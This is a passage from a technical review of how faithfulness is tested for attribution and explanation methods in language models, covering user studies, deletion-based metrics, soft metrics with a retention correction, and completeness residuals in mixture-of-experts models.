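ELIA sends the heatmap and a summary of its highest scores to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model that writes an explanation in English or German. ELIA then splits the explanation into claims and checks them against the scores. It confirmed 87% to 92% of the claims, depending on the attribution method.

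These percentages are less reassuring than they seem. In an example from Eidt and Feldhus, the full stop at the end of the prompt has a high average score, and the written explanation describes it as having a "critical role in shaping the entire generated text". ELIA marks this as verified because the score of 0.17 exceeds a threshold of 0.12. That confirms the score is high, but not that the full stop played this role. High scores are common on tokens with little content, so a model that must explain every bright cell will often invent a reason for one. For claims that software can't look up in the data, the checker uses Qwen again, and a model may judge its own explanation plausible.

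### What happened when people used them

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. Each spent about an hour with three kinds of analysis and rated them from 1 to 5. The attribution heatmap had the lowest median rating, a 3 for ease of use, even with a written explanation beside it. The other two analyses were rated significantly higher. In interviews, the students called heatmaps confusing, and many felt overwhelmed by a large graph of the model's internal features. They preferred to explore a small part of the graph at a time. This supports pruning, although the graph showed internal features rather than words.

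The students also answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations reduced the advantage of experience. But with scores this high, the questions may have been too easy to show a difference, and the study had no group without the explanations. The pages also presented different analyses, so the low rating for the heatmap could reflect the difficulty of attribution as well as the layout.

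Another experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), found that people felt they understood more and reported more trust when explanation charts came with short AI-written texts. It didn't measure whether they actually understood the charts better or noticed more errors. If written explanations can contain stories like the one about the full stop, more trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

In the largest of these studies of highlighted text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners news articles with coloured passages and asked which colouring better explained a model's summary. When the colourings differed in unit size, 56% preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases and 44% preferred sentences only, a difference that could be due to chance.

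The participants' judgements of fidelity were a poor guide to what the model depended on. Between 55% and 60% thought that maps based on the similarity between old and new summaries were more faithful, while about 35% chose maps based on the model's log-probabilities. Yet the log-probability maps had performed well on all three automatic measures. The participants also didn't significantly favour the researchers' variant of LIME over PartitionSHAP, which scores clusters of tokens, although the variant did better in the automatic tests. The participants saw only the article and the summary, so they could judge whether a highlight looked plausible, but not whether the model used it.

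In Boyle and colleagues' smaller study, ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four experts then compared some of these with maps from two automatic methods. The experts chose the hand-made map as most helpful 64% of the time, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. The advantage was largest for questions that required combining several facts, where the important phrases rarely match a fixed unit. However, the preferences come from only four people. CafGa also reduces each answer to true or false, for instance by checking whether it contains "no", so the result may not carry over to explanations of whole paragraphs. Beginners rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for people with machine-learning experience.

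None of these studies tested arcs or a pruned graph of the text, and none showed people the same scores in two layouts. Interpreto uses clickable text by default, and Tenney and colleagues built their tool around it, but they support their design with worked examples rather than a user study. Clickable text still seems the best starting point for long prompts, with a small sentence-level matrix beside it to show readers which parts of the answer are worth clicking.

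## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Testing whether a model's output depended on the highlighted words requires changing the input and running the model again. Nguyen's rule for such tests is to change only the inputs that were eligible for credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the attribution explains.

A test that breaks the rule can make a correct map look wrong. If an analyst explains "noir" with the French prefix fixed, only the English words can receive credit. Deleting "chien" may make the probability of "noir" fall sharply, but the map did not score "chien". Similarly, a contrastive map for "barking" over "crying" gives "from" a score near zero. Deleting "from" would greatly lower the probability of "barking", so the map would look wrong unless the test measures the difference between the two words' probabilities. *A Systematic Comparison between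 Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses a measure of this kind, the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and its alternative after masking.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −2.0 given its prompt. If we remove the top-ranked prompt word and leave the passage unchanged, the log-probability falls to −5.0. If we remove a random prompt word instead, it falls to −2.6. The first deletion makes the passage about 20 times less likely, and the second makes it about 1.8 times less likely.

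We need the random word because almost any deletion damages a prompt a little. Removing the top word has an effect 2.4 larger than removing the random word. In practice, averaging over several random words is better, since a single one might be a comma or an important word. The result shows only that the top word matters more than a typical word. If removing the third-ranked word lowered the log-probability to −6.0, the ranking would be wrong even though its top word passed the test.

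### Re-scoring the old text or generating a new one

This example keeps the passage fixed and measures how its probability changes when the prompt is shortened, which tests how strongly a removed word supports that exact text. Letting the model write a new passage from the shortened prompt would instead test whether it would have written something else without the word.

Deleting a prompt word can greatly lower a token's log-probability without changing the output, or lower it only slightly and change the output. Suppose a model always outputs the most probable token. Deleting one word lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.55, so its log-probability falls by 0.55, but the model still outputs "Paris". In another prompt, a deletion lowers "Paris" from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises "Lyon" to 0.50. The log-probability of "Paris" falls by only 0.04, but the model now outputs "Lyon", which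 may also change the tokens that follow.

Re-scoring is the right test for most attribution maps, because they explain a fixed text. Poché and colleagues advise users of their library to generate the text first and then pass it in as the target. Regenerating is better for testing claims about behaviour, such as whether a model would still have recommended the quiche without a certain line in the prompt. Regenerating requires a way to compare texts and, if the model samples its words, many new answers.

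Re-scoring can understate a word's role in a long answer. If the answer mentions "Paris" twice, the first mention is still in the input when the second is scored, so the second mention's probability hardly falls. Looking at the fall for each token as well as the total helps.

### Testing a whole ranking

A deletion curve records the score as inputs are removed one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest. Suppose the probability of an answer starts at 0.80 and drops to 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 as four words are removed. The average height is 0.31. If the reverse order gives 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10, the average is 0.59. The first ranking is better because it places the important word earlier. An insertion curve records the score as words are added to an empty input in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early.

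Some researchers plot the amount of change instead of the score, which reverses how the curves are read. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, plot how often the predicted label flips, so a good ranking has a high deletion curve and a low insertion curve.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a set of highlighted words $r$ rather than the full order. For an input $x$ and the model's answer $y$,

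$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted words. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it hurts, and low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone preserve the answer.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that are normalised using the model's output on an empty input, and they reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.45 without the highlight, 0.80 with only the highlight, and 0.30 with an empty input. The full text raises the probability by 0.60 over the empty input. Keeping only the highlight preserves 0.50 of that increase, so normalised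 sufficiency is 0.83. Removing the highlight lowers the probability by 0.45, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.75.

The two measures can give different results when evidence is duplicated or split between sentences. If two sentences state the same fact and only one is highlighted, the highlighted sentence is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing. If the answer needs both sentences, removing the highlighted one hurts the prediction, but keeping it alone is not enough. A low score on one measure therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is bad.

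The evaluator also has to choose how many words to highlight. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) averages comprehensiveness over the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words that contribute positively. Zhao and Aletras average over 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In their shortest dataset, where sentences average 18 words, 1% and 5% of an average sentence are each less than one word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes and has every method remove the same number of tokens. Without such a limit, a method that highlights long phrases would remove more text and probably appear more faithful.

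The 2024 paper on adversarial sensitivity also correlates each map with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each word separately. This check is quick, but plain occlusion always gets a perfect result because its scores are leave-one-out scores. The check also penalises methods such as ContextCite for finding duplicated evidence that leave-one-out misses.

### Soft metrics and the words they keep

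Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat all the highlighted words alike. If one method gives "like" and "movie" scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.6, both highlight the same two words and get the same result. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions that use the scores themselves. In soft sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps a random 80% of the numbers in its embedding, and the rest are set to zero. Soft comprehensiveness sets a random 80% to zero instead. Both use every word's score, so they don't need a cut-off for which words to highlight.

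To compare the metrics, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated a real attribution above random scores. They used five attribution methods on four English classification datasets:

| | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The soft versions did better, but random guessing would pick the real attribution half the time. Ties may explain part of the low scores, since the formulas set some changes to zero and a tie doesn't count as a success. The attributions may also have often been no better than random on these models. The comparison assumes that they were better, so it can't distinguish a bad metric from a bad explanation.

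Later researchers adapted the soft metrics to language models by keeping or dropping whole words at random and measuring how far the next-token distribution moves. The measure is the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If blanking the whole input moves the distribution by 0.8, and keeping words according to their scores moves it by 0.6, soft sufficiency is $(0.8 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25$.

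Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A word's score is its probability of staying, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the prompt. Suppose method A gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A keeps 1.64 words on average and B keeps 2.4. B will usually get the better sufficiency score just because it keeps more of the prompt. Comprehensiveness has the same problem, except that higher scores remove more words.

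The correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of staying equals a set target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

With a target of 0.6, the power for A is 0.5, which turns its scores into B's. The two methods then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction can't always reach the target, because a score of exactly zero stays zero at any positive power. If nine tenths of the scores are zero, no positive power can raise the average above 0.1.

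The rankings changed a great deal. These are the sufficiency results for some of the methods on film reviews, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The two columns of scores use different scales, so only the order is comparable:

| | Words kept on average | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
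| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention, while Value Zeroing blanks a word's representation inside the network. Correcting the metric moved random scores from second place to last and Value Zeroing from last to second. Random scores also ranked last in corrected sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, on both main models, Llama and Mistral.

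Corrected comprehensiveness is less convincing. Random scores averaged 0.779 on Llama, higher than attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAgent, and on Mistral they beat gradient times input and plain gradients. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on Llama this depended on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores ran from 1.6 to 2.4. No score on the other datasets was above 0.82, and without that one dataset Grad-ELLM would rank fourth of nine. Huang and Chan also used these same metrics to choose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. The case for Grad-ELLM is therefore weaker than the case for controlling how many words survive, which is strong.

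The flaw also affects results from before the correction. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected soft metrics in HETA's main tests, so some of HETA's wide lead may reflect the average size of its scores.

### Completeness and expert routing

Checking completeness doesn't require deleting any words. One computes the residual, the mismatch between the summed attributions and the change in the target score:

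$$\text{residual} = \frac{\big|\sum_i R_i - (S(x) - S(x'))\big|}{|S(x) - S(x')|}.$$

This check is useful for Integrated Gradients, which should satisfy completeness apart from numerical error. It doesn't show that the method assigns credit to the right words, because a method that assigned all the credit to the first word of every prompt would also have a residual of zero.

Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients had large residuals on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and traced them mainly to routing, which chooses the sub-networks (experts) for each token. The model may switch experts along the path from the baseline to the input, making the score jump.

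Integrated Gradients leaves out any jump in the score when a model switches between experts. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the model uses an expert that always outputs 0, and from 0.5 on it uses one that outputs $x$. The score rises by 1 in total, but the gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only 0.5. The residual of 0.5 is the jump at the switch, where there is no gradient to add up. If the model uses the second expert along the whole path, the gradient is 1 throughout and the residual is 0.

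Nguyen compared recomputing the choice of experts at every step with freezing the choice the model made on the real input. Recomputing gave a median residual over 60 questions of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Values above 100% are possible because a coarse sum can overshoot. Freezing gave a median of 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200, and its residual was lower than with recomputing on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

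Two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, behaved similarly in a pilot. A programming error is an unlikely cause, because Nguyen's software was correct to within 0.001% on a linear model, where the exact attributions are known. The diffusion model Steerling replays the order in which it filled in the words. Its residual mostly shrank with more steps and reached 13% at 2,048 steps in one version, but Steerling also differs from OLMoE in many other ways.

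Freezing also slightly changes the question, because the baseline score becomes what the chosen experts would have produced on an empty input, where the model might have used different experts. With a residual of 17%, the attributions are still far from complete.

Even so, the rankings contained useful information. Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests on 12 positions per target token and compared the results with five random orders. Integrated Gradients beat random order on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). A large residual is therefore a reason to distrust the amounts, such as a claim that a word contributed 30% of the score, but not to discard the ranking. Random order is a weak baseline, though, and the percentages don't show by how much the method beat it.

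Nguyen cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear explanation methods can fail to outperform random guessing on some practical tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on a misleading feature.

### Small changes instead of deletions

Yin and colleagues proposed two tests that work without deleting words from the sentence. Sensitivity, which they also used on the parser, measures the smallest change to the top-ranked words' embeddings that alters the prediction. To measure stability, they search for the synonym replacements that most change the explanation's ranking of the words while keeping the model's score nearly the same, then report the correlation between the old and new rankings.

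On reviews from Yelp, with the classifier BERT, the tests put the methods in very different orders:

| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Change needed (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.480 | 1.135 | 0.662 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.417 | 1.350 | 0.793 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.832 |
| Gradient norm | 0.273 | 1.034 | 0.798 |
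| Random scores | 0.166 | 1.641 | −0.254 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness but almost no stability. Part of the instability may come from the random variations of the text that LIME draws, which can change its map between two runs on the same sentence.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of importance. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model rates a review containing "hate" as positive. Deleting "hate" hardly lowers the positive score, so the word is unimportant by comprehensiveness. But a small change that made the word more negative could flip the prediction, so it is important by sensitivity.

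Stability is the weakest of the three as evidence of faithfulness. A method that always ranked words from left to right would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did. A model can also give two sentences the same score for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should then differ between them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from the model rather than the explanation.

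### Planting the evidence

All of these tests lack a known right answer, but researchers can create one by building the data or the model so that only certain inputs can matter. In a strict version of this, Zaqy and Bent built images where one half controlled only a length that the decoder discards, so that half couldn't affect the prediction at all.

Even there, a small design change would have invalidated the test. Zaqy and Bent mixed some of the relevant half's information into the part of the network that computes the length. If they had mixed information in both directions, the supposedly irrelevant half would have influenced the prediction up to 10.8 times as strongly as the relevant half, so an explanation that credited the irrelevant half would have been correct. They therefore checked the trained networks and found that that half had practically no influence.

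Planting evidence in text usually gives a less strict test. The marker that Jain and colleagues put before names and the malicious instruction in the ContextCite test were strong cues, but the model could still have used other words. A researcher should confirm that removing the cue changes the output before treating it as the evidence an explanation should identify. Obvious cues may also be easier for an explanation method to find than evidence spread over a paragraph.

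*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also tests explanation methods on texts in which neither particular words nor their positions carry information about the label. If a method still consistently favours certain words or the start of the text, the preference probably comes from the method. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are less informative here, because removing any word may have a similarly small effect on a model that relies on no particular word.

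Agreement with human annotations or grammar rules is easier to obtain, but the model may have used a cue that the rule leaves out, as with "Many people have".

### When deletion creates unnatural text

The most common objection to deletion tests is that they give the model text unlike its training data. A large drop in the model's score may then result from the broken sentences rather than the importance of the deleted word. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same concern about sufficiency tests, which can reduce a paragraph to a few disconnected words.

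Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how serious this is for language models. They altered the top-ranked words in film reviews and counted a result as unnatural if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original reviews. They used two versions of Gemma with two billion parameters, one fine-tuned on the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

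| What happened to the words | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replacement with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Replacement with an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The objection is therefore serious for the general model, which is closer to what most people use, and minor for the fine-tuned one.

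Their own test uses the rewriting by masking the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores and having a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with text meant to change the prediction to the second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to half of the text. If the attribution is good, few words should need replacing. On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, gradient norm required replacing 32–35% of the words, compared with 44–46% for random scores. Integrated Gradients did no better than random, but it used only five steps, far fewer than usual. On news articles, every method was within four percentage points of random.

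A test based on rewriting can reward an explanation for highlighting places where a new word could change the prediction, whether or not the original word mattered. In "The film was long and funny", the editor could flip the prediction by replacing "long" with "terrible", even if "long" had played no part in the original prediction.

Another response is to retrain the model on texts with missing words, so that gaps become familiar. Pramanik and colleagues say that their retraining tests ranked HETA and competing methods in the same order as their other tests, but they don't report the numbers. Retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different model, which may learn to use substitutes for the missing words. Güngör and colleagues suspected that their tagger did this.

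Soft masks and small changes to embeddings alter the input less, but a partly blanked embedding doesn't correspond to any word either, as Huang and Chan admit about their metric. *Noiser* (2025), an attribution method, limits this problem by keeping the noise small enough that the prediction doesn't change.

None of these alternatives is good enough to replace plain deletion everywhere. Comparing with random deletions removes only part of the effect of broken text, because losing a verb may damage a sentence more than losing an adverb. A test is worth repeating with a second kind of replacement. In the Jacobian Scopes experiments, using a padding token instead of zeros removed the one clear win for Integrated Gradients.

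### Measuring distance between structured outputs

A deletion test on a clock time, a direction or a tree also needs a way to measure how far the output moved. Plain subtraction fails for clock times. If deleting some pixels moves a prediction from 23:50 to 00:10, subtraction gives 23 hours and 40 minutes, although the times are 20 minutes apart. Those pixels would look far more important than ones that moved the prediction from noon to six. For times $a$ and $b$ in hours, the right distance is

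$$d(a, b) = \min\big(|a - b|,\; 24 - |a - b|\big).$$

For gaze, Zaqy and Bent use the angle between the two directions, computed from their dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. Without the scaling, two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 0.5 would appear to be 60 degrees apart.

Rotations also need care because software often stores them as quaternions, which are lists of four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same rotation. The distance between $q$ and $q'$ is therefore $2\arccos|q \cdot q'|$. Without the absolute value, the formula could give a distance of 360 degrees between two quaternions that represent the same rotation.

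For boxes and masks, the natural distance is based on their overlap. For a whole parse tree, it can be the number of words whose head changed. If the explanation covers only one link, the test should measure the change in that link's score and use the rest of the tree as a check. If a deletion disturbs the rest of the tree, as in Yin and colleagues' parsing experiment, a drop in the link's score is harder to interpret.

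A distance measures how far a prediction moved but not in which direction. To test the signs of their maps, Zaqy and Bent deleted the 100 most positive pixels one at a time and checked whether the predicted time moved opposite to the attributed direction. With a projected Grad-CAM-style map, it did so 66.1% of the time for one network, but only 48.7% of the time after retraining, which is about chance. A map can therefore be good at finding influential pixels but unreliable about the direction of their effects.

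### Matching the test to the output

| Test | Works well for | Works poorly for |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Generated tokens and passages, gaze, poses | Parse trees, because each deletion removes a node |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Class labels, short answers | Parse trees and tags, if the named words disappear |
| Soft versions, with the correction | Class labels, next-token predictions | Final outputs of a search, unless one measures a score before it |
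| Completeness | Any smooth score, with methods such as Integrated Gradients | Final tags, trees and boxes, which change in jumps |
| Known or planted evidence | Any output for which one can build or verify the evidence | Open-ended text with many possible reasons |
| Sensitivity | Class labels, single tags and links | Long generated text, where almost any change alters some word |
| Stability | Any output with a score that stays nearly the same | Words whose synonyms change the correct output |

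Tagging is the least tested of these outputs. Zhao and Aletras left both sequence labelling and other languages to future work. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) has since applied the soft metrics to multilingual models, dividing each result by the result for random scores, so a value above 1 is better than chance. Three searches of later preprints found no study that applies the soft metrics to sequence labelling, though one may exist.

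Such a test seems feasible. For "Manchester United", one could softly mask the rest of the sentence and measure the difference between the organisation reading and its strongest rival. The name would stay intact because masking it would change what there is to tag. To test evidence inside the name, one could swap in another club's name and see whether the difference holds.
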